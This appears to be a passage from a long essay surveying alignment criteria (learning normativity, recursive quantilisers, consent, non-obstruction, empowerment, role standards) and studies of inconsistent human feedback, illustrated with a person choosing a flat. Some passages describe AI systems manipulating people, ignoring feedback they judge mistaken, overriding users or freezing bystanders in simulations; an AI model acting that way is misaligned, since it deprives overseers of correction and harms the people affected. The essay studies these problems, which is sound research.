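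His first requirement is that the system can learn even though any piece of feedback may be wrong, so people must be able to give uncertain feedback. Suppose Ana says that flat B is better for her than flat C, and the AI assumes she is four times as likely to say this if it's true as if it's false. If the AI gave both flats the same probability of being better before she answered, it now gives B a probability of 80%. Two equally strong pieces of evidence for C would then reduce this to 20%. If the AI had treated her answer as certain, no later evidence could have changed the probability.

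Weighing evidence in this way isn't enough when Ana keeps making the same mistake, so the system must also be able to reinterpret feedback. It might learn that someone's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. If Ana favours B whenever she answers from a crowded train, it might infer that these answers reflect her annoyance with the train.

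Demski also assumes that nobody can write down a perfect loss function, which training tries to minimize. If designers can't specify what Ana wants, the AI can learn it, but then they have to specify how it should learn from her. If they can't do that either, the AI can learn how to learn, which requires another rule. Demski thinks each step gains something, since people can give useful feedback about learning methods as well as flats. He therefore requires learning at every level, without a final level that the designers have to get right.

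There are infinitely many levels, and people can give feedback on only a few. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains that without some connection between levels, the higher ones would stay highly uncertain and make learning at the lower ones almost impossible. So what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at most levels. If Ana objects when the AI talks her out of caring about daylight, the AI should also learn not to talk her into a convenient rule about which of her answers count.

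The remaining requirements concern feedback on how the AI reasons. Demski told a reader that rating only results encourages manipulation, because the theory that people value whatever their feedback favours predicts that feedback very accurately. Ana must be able to object to this theory even if the AI has not yet done anything wrong. Her objections must be able to apply to every part of the system, including the part that processes objections.

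The AI must also generalise from such feedback, which ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't do. Suppose it gives a manipulative hypothesis a probability of 20%, a close variant another 20%, and harmless hypotheses the remaining 60%. If Ana rules out the manipulative hypothesis, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, so the variant rises to 25% even though she wanted it to fall.

### Recursive quantilisers

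Demski sketches a system built from quantilisers to show that his requirements aren't impossible to meet. Quantilisers choose the same way Kosoy's protocol chooses its questions. A quantiliser uses a value function to rank the outputs of a "safe distribution", in which catastrophes are rare, and picks at random from the best fraction q. If a random output from the safe distribution is catastrophic with probability c, the quantiliser's output is catastrophic with probability at most c/q. It therefore gets some benefit from the value function without relying on it completely.

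Demski wants to learn the value function, the safe distribution and the fraction as well, using more quantilisers. Each candidate in his system contains all three, together with an answer to the actual question, such as which flat to rent. One round works like this:

1. Draw three candidates at random.
2. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third.
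3. Run a quantiliser with these parts. Its output is a new candidate.

Repeating this builds a tree in which candidates choose other candidates. Demski looks for a stationary distribution, a mix of candidates that another round would leave unchanged. The AI draws a candidate from this mix and uses that candidate's answer. People can give feedback on a flat, a value function or a way of judging value functions. The AI converts all of this feedback into evidence about which starting mixes are good.

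Demski thought the design did well on learning at all levels, but he found two serious faults. The system can never change how it converts feedback into evidence, so it can't reinterpret feedback. The starting mix could also consist mainly of harmful candidates that choose innocent-looking successors with subtle flaws. By the time the mix settles, the original candidates have disappeared, so feedback against them has no effect.

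*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) revises the design so that the candidates are question-answering systems. People supply the first safe distribution and loss function, and the first round takes their feedback literally. Later rounds use value functions from the surviving systems, which are supposed to understand what people meant. Ana can always influence the outcome through the first round, and the AI can still end up interpreting her words differently. Demski warns that a practical version, trained in stages, might start ignoring her feedback partway through training because it has concluded that she must be mistaken. This design would let the system improve on human ways of deliberating, unlike HCH, in which a person makes every decision.

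By the end of that post, Demski doubted that quantilisers were the right starting point. If q is 1%, each round can multiply the risk by 100, so a risk of 1 in a million could grow to 1 in 100 after two rounds and to 100% after three. He hoped that better value functions could reduce the risk at each round. For example, if the first round carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 1 in 5,000. But he had no argument that the improvement would be large enough.

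He also suggests that the system should consider only candidates close to one that is already good, and stop when it can't safely improve. But even a small change can be dangerous, because a candidate might share nearly all of its predecessor's values and still prefer a successor with opposite values.

### What would make one outcome correct

Many distributions can be stationary, so stationarity alone may not determine the result. Suppose there are three kinds of candidate, which care about rent, journey and daylight. Every safe distribution contains equal numbers of each kind, every candidate's value function ranks its own kind first, and q is 10%. Each new candidate is then of the same kind as the one that supplied the value function. If half of the starting candidates care about rent, 30% about the journey and 20% about daylight, these shares never change. Any other starting shares would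 also be stationary, so Ana's flat depends entirely on the starting shares.

Feedback could change the starting shares, but the AI needs some reason to believe one piece of feedback over another. In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen describes the underlying problem, which is that a system seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another.

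Jérémy reviewed Demski's agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman and came to a similar conclusion. If we can't fully trust any feedback, learning what people mean by it just restates the problem. If one principle applies at all levels, something still has to provide feedback on how to apply it. If a single level judges itself, the result depends heavily on its initial assumptions, and different self-examining systems may reach different conclusions about the same norms. The reviewers found none of these solutions satisfying, but they didn't think a research agenda needed to offer a satisfying one, and they considered the questions worthwhile.

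They also objected to the language example. Journalists and fiction writers treat facts differently, and readers of different genres want different things. An AI could surpass people at many kinds of writing without approaching any single correct use of language. The same objection applies to Ana if what she means by "the right flat" depends on whether she is thinking about money or about how she wants to live.

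"We can't avoid all assumptions", Demski writes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, but he argues that a loss function assumes far more than designers intend. Designers mean that good things lie roughly in some direction, while the AI treats the loss function as an exact specification of what is good. In a reply under *Learning Normativity*, he also gives something close to a standard of correctness, which is that we should not be able to find a better mechanism, because we could tell the system whatever we would say in favour of an alternative and it would take that into account.

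This standard would rule out the windowless room, since Ana could easily explain what is wrong with it. But it may not identify one best outcome, because a system that rents her B and a system that rents her C might both have an answer to every objection she can put into words. The standard also requires the system to give her objections the right weight, which was the original problem.

Rohin Shah questioned whether people can give good feedback on methods for learning methods, since they overlook things in the abstract that would be obvious in a concrete case. He asked whether Demski would accept a system limited to five levels if people could not judge a sixth. Demski replied that the system should reason as if it had received the feedback people would give with more working memory, to the extent that they consider such people better reasoners. This is a normative assumption, similar to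 Christiano's appeal to what a person would say with more time.

Shah would also accept a less demanding standard. He thinks an AI that has learned a reasonable notion of being helpful would probably be fine, and that people could correct its methods as it became more capable. Demski expects any fixed way of interpreting feedback to fail in a sufficiently powerful system, and he objects to "probably fine" as a safety argument unless someone estimates the probability.

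Another reader suggested starting by assuming that people are trying to communicate. The AI would consider why Ana said this rather than something else, and might treat its own source code as an imperfect message from its designers. Demski agreed that his design lacked this idea, but he didn't want to build in a fixed model of communication that the AI could never outgrow. The reader accepted the criticism and said there was almost no theory to show that an AI could outgrow such a model.

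A system that judges itself is hard to define mathematically. Under *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains that each hypothesis would have to specify how to evaluate hypotheses, so the AI's confidence in a hypothesis could depend on its confidence in that same hypothesis. An observation would change the probabilities directly, then change them again as hypotheses that rate each other highly rose or fell together, which seems to violate Bayes' theorem. Demski has continued his series *Pointing at Normativity* with posts such as *Meaning & Agency* and *Complete Feedback*, and has separately proposed a criterion based on consent.

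### Learning values without a ground truth

In *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024), Joel Saarinen starts from the possibility that no outcome is correct in the sense the reviewers were looking for. He argues that no fixed set of values gives the right action in every situation, because a small change in circumstances can change which value should apply. Leaving a party early is usually fine, for example, but perhaps not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. A commenter pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning already allows for human error. Saarinen asked in reply whether such models don't still assume an ultimate reward function behind the errors.

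He compares Demski's design with two approaches from philosophy. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider people who can't compare their utilities because the utilities have no common unit. If Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, each estimates how much more is at stake for one than for the other. They take turns moving their estimates closer together until they agree, and whoever has more at stake by the agreed estimate gets the cookie. The result is a convention, which could have been different if they had started with other estimates or if one had been more accommodating.

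Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change over time take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves want. In Saarinen's example, someone is deciding whether to save 15% or 10% of their income for retirement. Saving 15% is worth 10 to the future self, 6 to the present self and 3 to the past self, while saving 10% is worth 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, 10% wins by about 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self counts for half and the others for a quarter each, 15% wins by 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to past selves who made sacrifices and to future selves who share more of one's present beliefs and hopes, but he leaves the exact weights to the person deciding. Ana could use the same method if she changed her mind from one day to the next, and which flat she gets could depend on the weights.

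Saarinen judges the approaches mainly by whether they lead to desirable behaviour and leave values open to revision. He concludes that recursive quantilisers are the most promising starting point, because they can always add another round of judgement and each round is supposed to improve on the last. He sees no comparable source of improvement in the other two approaches. For example, two people might agree on a convention of robbing a bank together, and someone's future self might have terrible values that still count in the average. But he thinks Demski's design would be hard to build, and he recommends extending it to address the problem of comparing different people's utilities.

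His conclusion depends on the claim that each round improves on the last, which Demski hoped for but didn't prove. In the case with three kinds of candidate, no number of rounds improves anything. Saarinen himself notes that people must first supply some standard of desirable behaviour for the task, and any improvement is measured against that standard. For Ana, someone would have to say what counts as a better choice of flat before the first round.

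## Criteria that leave out what the human wants

The AI needs a standard for judging which flat is better only if it chooses the flat. If Ana chooses, we can judge the AI by how it treats her while she does. Four proposals take this approach, each with a different test of whether an AI is aligned: whether it acts only with her consent, never gets in the way of her goals, increases her influence over the future, or meets the standards of its role.

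### Acting only with informed consent

Demski, who also proposed learning normativity, has sketched a criterion based on consent. One of his examples is a golem, an artificial being, that hates every moment of its life and would prefer to die. It can't admit this to itself and sincerely says that it loves life. It might discover the truth if it thought for long enough, but not for a long time. An AI that acted on the golem's real preference, or on what the golem would say after long enough reflection, would kill it. Demski describes an AI that wouldn't kill it, because the decision belongs to the golem. This AI might talk to the golem about what it wants, but wouldn't set out to convince it that it wants to die.

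Under this criterion, an AI may act only when it is confident that a person wants the action and understands its consequences. Demski imagines a household robot that sits still until it is confident that its owner has read the instruction booklet. It asks questions about her commands only after she has agreed to discuss them. It doesn't pry into her private life, even if that would be the fastest way to learn her values, because she wouldn't have expected such questions when she agreed to talk about chores.

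The human doesn't have to give her consent in words. If the robot knows that she likes cream in her coffee, it can add cream without asking, since otherwise she would have to approve every movement of its arm. A spoken "yes" isn't always enough, for example if someone is threatening her. The robot therefore has to infer consent, and Demski suggests that it should need more confidence when more is at stake.

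Nobody can understand all the consequences of an action. A trip to buy bananas slightly changes the weather, and so may change which cities hurricanes hit years later. Demski thinks the owner can consent to the trip without knowing these effects. But if the robot walked to the shop in exactly the way that would cause storms and an economic collapse, it would need her consent to those results too. The definition therefore needs a measure of how far the results depart from what she expects, and he doesn't have one.

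For Ana, the criterion clearly forbids the AI to sign a lease behind her back. It is less clear when she has consented to a particular flat. She accepts C 80% of the time when the AI offers it as an alternative to A, but only 40% of the time when the AI offers it as an alternative to B. If consent requires only that she understands the lease in front of her, she could consent to any of the three flats, depending on which comparison the AI offers. If consent also requires that she would usually keep the flat after comparing it with each of the others, she can't consent to any of them.

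Demski admits that the approach probably runs into all the conceptual difficulties of value learning, if not more. To tell whether its owner has given informed consent, the robot has to infer what she believes and what she wants, and both inferences require assumptions about her rationality. A reader asked what the approach gains, since an AI that had learned a person's values would respect her autonomy anyway if she valued it. Demski replied that consent is a safeguard in case value learning goes wrong. Manipulating people usually involves deceiving them, and a rule of informed consent forbids that deception even when the AI calculates that manipulation would serve their values.

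*Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* examines Rohin Shah's similar suggestion that a well-motivated AI could explain the options and ask people what they prefer, and if their answers depended on the wording, ask how they would like to be asked. The essay argues that this works only because the AI is already well-motivated. An AI with bad aims would look for ways around a rule that it must ask, and an AI whose only aim was to follow the rule might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who constantly gave it feedback. Even knowing when to ask requires some grasp of human values. For example, a robot has no reason to ask before moving six centimetres to the right unless there is a cat between it and the wall.

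A commenter replied that one person can ask another sensible questions without knowing what the other would value after long reflection, and thought a careful human could even help an alien without causing a catastrophe. The essay's author doubted this, because the human would first need a theory of the alien's mind. The commenter agreed that the human should learn such a theory first and act cautiously until then, but the two disagreed about how hard it is to learn. Ana is a much easier case than an alien, but the AI still needs a theory of her mind to recognise her consent.

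### Never leaving the person worse off

In 2020, the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a criterion that he calls non-obstruction. It requires that switching on the AI doesn't reduce a person's ability to achieve any goal in a stated set S. For each goal P in S, let pol(P) be the policy she would actually follow if P were her goal. Let V(P) be how well she would do by the standard of P if she followed that policy. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

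V(P | AI on) ≥ V(P | AI off) for every P in S

Turner would compare results over a limited period, such as a year, and overlook very small losses.

Suppose the three goals in S are to get flat A, to get flat B and to get flat C. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Without the AI, Ana would have a 60% chance of getting whichever flat she tried for, because other people want the flats too.

| What the AI does | If her goal is A | If her goal is B | If her goal is C | Non-obstructive? |
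|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | The baseline |
| Rents C at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Persuades all three landlords to wait a week | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Speeds up applications for A only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |

The criterion's main advantage is that the AI doesn't need to know which goal is Ana's. The AI that asks the landlords to wait would pass even if she had none of these goals. The criterion also rules out harmful manipulation without defining it. In Turner's example, a person asks an AI for help buying shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever she wanted at the start, so the AI has obstructed most of the preferences she might have had.

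Turner presents non-obstruction as the reason for wanting an AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it and it doesn't manipulate them. He points out that an AI could be non-obstructive without being corrigible, for example if it gave people more resources and left them alone but couldn't be modified. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a person as vigilant if she tells the AI to shut down whenever carrying on would be worse for her. They prove, roughly, that if an AI remains non-obstructive under every change to her behaviour and utilities that preserves her vigilance, it must keep her vigilant and obey her when she tells it to shut down. It must obey because, if it would ever ignore that instruction, there are possible utilities by which shutting down would have been better.

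The assumption about the human is in pol, which is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goal from her policy. Non-obstruction starts from many goals and requires knowing what policy she would follow for each, including goals she doesn't have. Even complete knowledge of Ana's actual policy wouldn't be enough for the AI to work out those other policies.

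The assumed planner can easily be more capable than the real person. Suppose the AI hides the terms of the lease in 300 pages. A person who reads everything and never makes a mistake loses nothing by this, so the AI satisfies a definition that assumes such a person, even though the real Ana could sign the wrong lease. A critic of Turner's proposal objected that the AI could leave people in a position where a small mistake would harm them badly, and then blame them for making it.

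Designers also have to choose the set of goals S. They can't include every possible goal, because one possible goal is that nobody ever switches on an AI, and any AI obstructs that goal. Turner would leave out goals such as torture too. For Ana, designers could include every ranking of the three flats, but choosing which goals deserve protection requires a normative assumption. Turner also acknowledges that real people may not have a payoff function, and that non-obstruction may become incoherent without one.

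The critic's main objection is that non-obstruction rules out any plan that makes results worse for even one goal in S. If one plan improves results by 1 for a single goal and changes nothing else, while another worsens results by 1 for that goal and improves them by 10 for all the others, only the first is allowed. Or suppose people can't yet tell two goals apart, and their current plan achieves everything possible for the first but only 40% for the second. An AI that knew of a plan achieving 99% for the first and far more than 40% for the second would be forbidden to mention it. Turner suggested allowing small losses, and the critic agreed that requiring 98% of the original value would deal with the likely cases. Turner also said he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand what people want from corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to optimise under.

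The result also depends on what would happen without the AI. If another AI would otherwise destroy everything, almost any behaviour counts as no worse than leaving the AI off. To avoid this, Turner imagines what people could achieve by their own efforts over a month or so. That seems a sensible baseline, but it is no longer what would really happen if the AI stayed off.

### Increasing a person's influence

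Empowerment requires neither a set of goals nor a policy for each. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens later, and an assistant built on it tries to increase that influence. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use a definition by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from 2005:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here, s is the present situation, A is a sequence of the person's actions, and S′ is the situation a fixed number of steps later. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so it doesn't depend on what she actually wants or does.

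If each action has only one possible result, Ana's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach. With three flats available, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the AI rents C for her and she can't undo the rental, her empowerment falls to zero. Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. With two flats left, Ana would have 1 bit, but if the letting office mixes up the two applications 11% of the time, she has only about half a bit. An AI that fixed the office's records would bring her empowerment back to 1 bit.

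The measure counts options regardless of their worth. Adding the windowless room raises Ana's empowerment to 2 bits, just as adding a beautiful fourth flat would. Signing any lease lowers her empowerment, so an AI whose only goal was to maximize it would have a reason to stop her from ever signing one.

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference by simulating a person who had to reach a goal on a grid. Heavy blocks were in the way, and only the AI could move them. When blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid, the AI that inferred goals always succeeded if it had two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% if neither was correct, and to 50% if it treated every square as a candidate. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. The AI that maximised empowerment always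 succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference worked perfectly.

They also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that earned an extra reward for keeping the craft controllable. This reward was a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final positions varied when the AI simulated random actions.

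Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right place, although they couldn't see where it was. The experiment therefore tested empowerment only alongside a goal, so it doesn't show that empowerment can replace one. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and just hovered, which is the same fault as preventing Ana from signing a lease.

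*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to more complicated environments. Its measure, effective empowerment, uses the person's actual policy instead of the best possible one. It adds up, over time, the mutual information between her next action and a randomly chosen later situation, with less weight on the distant future. The AI learns the measure from experience and needs no model of her goals. The method outperformed earlier ones on grids like those of Du and colleagues and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together.

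The only structural assumption is that the person takes actions. But Myers and colleagues assume much more to prove that raising effective empowerment helps her. Their theorem assumes that she is noisily rational, as in the Boltzmann model, that she can reach every situation, and that rewards are spread evenly over all situations, so the windowless room is as likely as any flat to be what she wants. Under these assumptions, effective empowerment over a long enough period sets a lower limit on her expected reward. Ana's choices among the flats don't fit the Boltzmann model, so the theorem doesn't cover her.

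Using the actual policy also makes effective empowerment depend on how predictable Ana is. If she always takes C when all three flats are available, her choice carries no information, so her effective empowerment for that choice is zero. If she picked a flat at random, it would be 1.58 bits. An AI that maximised this measure and could influence her policy might therefore have a reason to keep her undecided. The 2005 definition avoids this problem because it ignores what she actually does.

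### One person's influence at another's expense

These experiments involved only one person and one assistant. But if the AI gets all three landlords to hold their flats for Ana, nobody else can rent them. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studied this kind of side effect by adding a bystander to the grids. The AI helped only the user. Both simulated people could stand on the goal at the same time, so one could reach it without keeping the other out. Yet on the example grids, assistants trained to increase the user's influence or choices reduced the bystander's, for instance by pushing a box into a corridor that the bystander needed.

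Yang and colleagues have since renamed the paper *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and extended it to 400 random layouts. They count the AI as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less influence than it would have with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
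|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference did at least as badly as empowerment in every row, so the harm isn't specific to empowerment. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it gained less from freezing the bystander.

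An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change increased the bystander's influence in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Weighting the two people equally was also arbitrary, and the definition of empowerment doesn't determine better weights. These tests used simulated people on small grids, so the percentages don't estimate how often real assistants would harm anyone.

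Research is also moving from grids to language models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner on estimating the empowerment of language-model agents, which is the AI's own influence. A criterion for Ana's assistant would need a comparable estimate of Ana's influence, and would have to specify which differences between situations count. The power to choose between two flats with different wallpaper is hardly worth as much as the power to choose between two cities.

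Demski's criterion is also hard to apply when other people are involved. A rule that required everyone's consent would stop the AI from doing anything. He suggests requiring consent only from the people an action affects, but an action that affected the whole future might then require everyone's consent.

### Standards for a role

Someone has to decide what the AI owes to Ana and to the other people looking for a flat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this decision should be part of the definition of alignment. In their view, an AI should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, and everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards. A narrow system would have standards for its task, while a general-purpose assistant would have to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

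Their argument starts from the fact that a person's preferences change over time and differ between contexts. An AI that tries to match these preferences has no clear target when they conflict. Learning a reward function can work for a narrow task if the person is willing to weigh everything that matters on a single scale. For example, Ana might happily let an AI sort flats by total monthly cost. But the AI shouldn't assume a single scale for rent, travel and daylight, because she hasn't put them on one.

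The standards for a letting assistant might require it to show Ana all the flats that meet her conditions, disclose every fee, take no secret commission and sign nothing without her authority. They could also forbid it to profit from a client's confusion, for example by using Ana's circular preferences as a money pump. That rule would protect her without specifying which flat she should have.

People may also find it easier to judge whether an AI met a standard than to say which result they prefer overall. Ana can say whether the AI told her about a fee even if she can't rank the flats. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current training methods for confusing these two kinds of judgement. If raters pick the reply they like better, each choice combines their judgements of honesty, politeness, usefulness and anything else they care about.

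This criterion doesn't require Ana to have a utility function, but it assumes that people can make reasonable judgements about standards and reach some agreement. Majority preferences among codes of conduct could be as circular as Ana's preferences among flats, even if every tenant, landlord and regulator had a consistent ranking. Instead of adding up preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which involve looking for principles people could agree to live under. Anyone using such a method still has to make normative assumptions about who takes part, what they know and what happens if they don't agree.

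The standards also can't leave out Ana's wishes altogether, because a good assistant pays attention to what its client wants. The AI still has to interpret her, but its role can limit how much interpretation it needs. A letting agent has to know her budget and whether she accepts a lease, but not what would make her life go best.

### Permission without a ranking

All four proposals can rule out renting the windowless room without Ana's knowledge, but they often can't rank the remaining options. Suppose one AI speeds up Ana's applications for A and another speeds up those for C. Both are non-obstructive, and Turner's inequality doesn't make either better. She might consent to either kind of help, and a code of conduct could allow both. Empowerment gives each a number, but the numbers are the same if both kinds of help improve her chances equally.

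An AI that does nothing can also pass some of these tests, because it never acts without consent and never leaves anyone worse off than if it were switched off. Shah thinks an AI that tries to do what a person wants offers much more than non-obstruction, because it improves her life rather than just not making it worse. Giving the AI duties can partly fix this problem. If its role requires it to answer Ana's questions and pass on her applications, for example, it would fail by doing nothing.

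The main defence of these criteria is that the AI doesn't need a ranking while people keep making the decisions. Ana can visit the flats, change her mind and choose one, and the AI has served her well if it gave her accurate information and kept her options open. Demski wants to protect autonomy for now, and accepts that people might later decide to let an AI fully optimise for their values. Shah adds that if an AI acts slowly enough and lets people correct it, they can steer it towards what they want. He cites a proof that, in one model of misalignment, people who can do this have a strategy that increases their utility.

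The defence makes a modest assumption about rationality. Turner expects giving people more influence to be good unless they are more anti-rational than rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that Ana's behaviour alone can't rule out that she gets nearly everything wrong, in which case more influence would harm her. This possibility is hard to take seriously, and rejecting it assumes far less than giving her a utility function does, but it is still an assumption about which of her choices express her values.

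Ana also has to be able to decide. Demski notes that people take protesting animals to the vet and change babies' nappies without consent, so a robot that required consent for everything couldn't do some ordinary household work. Adults have a similar problem if a decision is too complicated for them to understand. An AI that carries out thousands of steps on Ana's behalf can't explain all of them to her, and its choice of which ones to mention influences her.

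Keeping options open also stops working when they expire. Suppose all three landlords want an answer by Friday and Ana is still switching between the flats on Thursday night. If the AI acts only with her consent and she gives none, she loses all three flats and may have to take the windowless room. She could avoid this by telling the AI on Monday to rent a particular flat if she hasn't chosen by the deadline. The AI then needs no theory of what she really wants, but she still has to name the flat, and her choice may depend on which two flats she compared last.

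## How well people answer the questions

Most of the criteria so far rely on people's answers or choices, such as Ana telling the AI which flat to rent if she misses the deadline. Modelling her as a human oracle assumes only that she gives some answer. Acting on her answers also assumes that she has an answer, gives the same one when the AI asks again or in other words, knows enough to judge, and reaches her answer without the AI steering her. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions.

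### Answers that depend on the question

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet had a high chance of a small win and the other a lower chance of a larger win. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal. If Ana chose flat B over flat C but offered to pay more rent for C, an AI that went by her choices would rent B, while an AI that went by her prices would rent C.

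A framing effect occurs when people answer differently because the same facts are described differently. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When they described the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22% chose the first.

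Kosoy suspects that much of the research on irrationality doesn't replicate, but these two effects have held up. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that preference reversals came from badly designed experiments, but found them anyway. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the disease experiment with 36 groups of participants and found a clear effect, though smaller than the original.

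One explanation is that people often construct a preference from whatever comes to mind when they are asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish these constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random over several months. Unlike a non-attitude, which gives no information about a person's values, a constructed preference at least shows what the person was weighing at the time.

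Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These figures don't show how common either is, because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of which exchanges give people something to have a preference about.

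Answering can also change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that asking about a preference already intervenes in it, citing research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. If Ana has no settled preference between B and C, her first answer may create one. This effect matters much less for the windowless room, which she disliked before anyone asked.

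### Asking the same question twice

An AI can check whether an answer is stable by asking again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as time on the waiting list and years of life gained. The study analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over at most two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons and included the same six questions twice, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

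On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Their answers were less stable on questions with more trade-offs. People who took longer to answer also gave slightly less stable answers, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each person found the question. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the hope that a few more minutes of thought will settle a hard choice. The study built on *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which asked a much smaller group similar questions over ten sessions.

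People's preferences between AI responses can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% for the 29 comparisons in which their first preference was slight and 74% for the other 46.

If Ana is asked twice to choose between A and C, and her answers are independent, she will give the same answer both times with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The probability is 58% for A and B and 52% for B and C, so the average is about 59%. This makes her about as consistent as these ten people were when their preferences were slight, but the sample is too small for more than a rough comparison.

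People are more consistent in other judgements. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order. The ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. It is probably easier to judge how similar two responses are than to judge which is better.

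The wording of the instructions can also affect people's answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced annotators worked from differently worded versions of the same instructions. Their agreement was about 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and rewording lowered it by about 0.07. Ghafouri and colleagues found larger effects when people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. They compared 281 pairs of ratings, each given by one person to two requests that meant the same thing. In about 71% of the pairs, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. That person may have failed to recognise the danger in the second version, which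 would be a lack of knowledge rather than of values.

Averaging many ratings didn't solve the problem in the harm data, because the inconsistencies didn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, because someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who scores mostly near the top of the scale has less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

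When a person's answer changes, the AI also has to decide which answer counts. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, and need to ask them for their reasons.

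### Conversations that help people form a view

Asking people for their reasons can also reveal that they mean different things by the same word. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on the better of two AI responses nearly 80% of the time, compared with a reference range of 60% to 75% given in the paper. But one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference.

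Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a language model to help people work out what they meant. In the first of two studies, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a simulated agent that picked apples near other agents' orchards. The conversation went roughly like this:

1. The person judged a few varied examples of the agent's behaviour and explained each judgement.
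2. The system guessed which features the person was using and suggested others.
3. The person said whether those features mattered and could revise the earlier judgements.
4. The system asked about the example it was least sure of, then used the whole conversation to predict further judgements.

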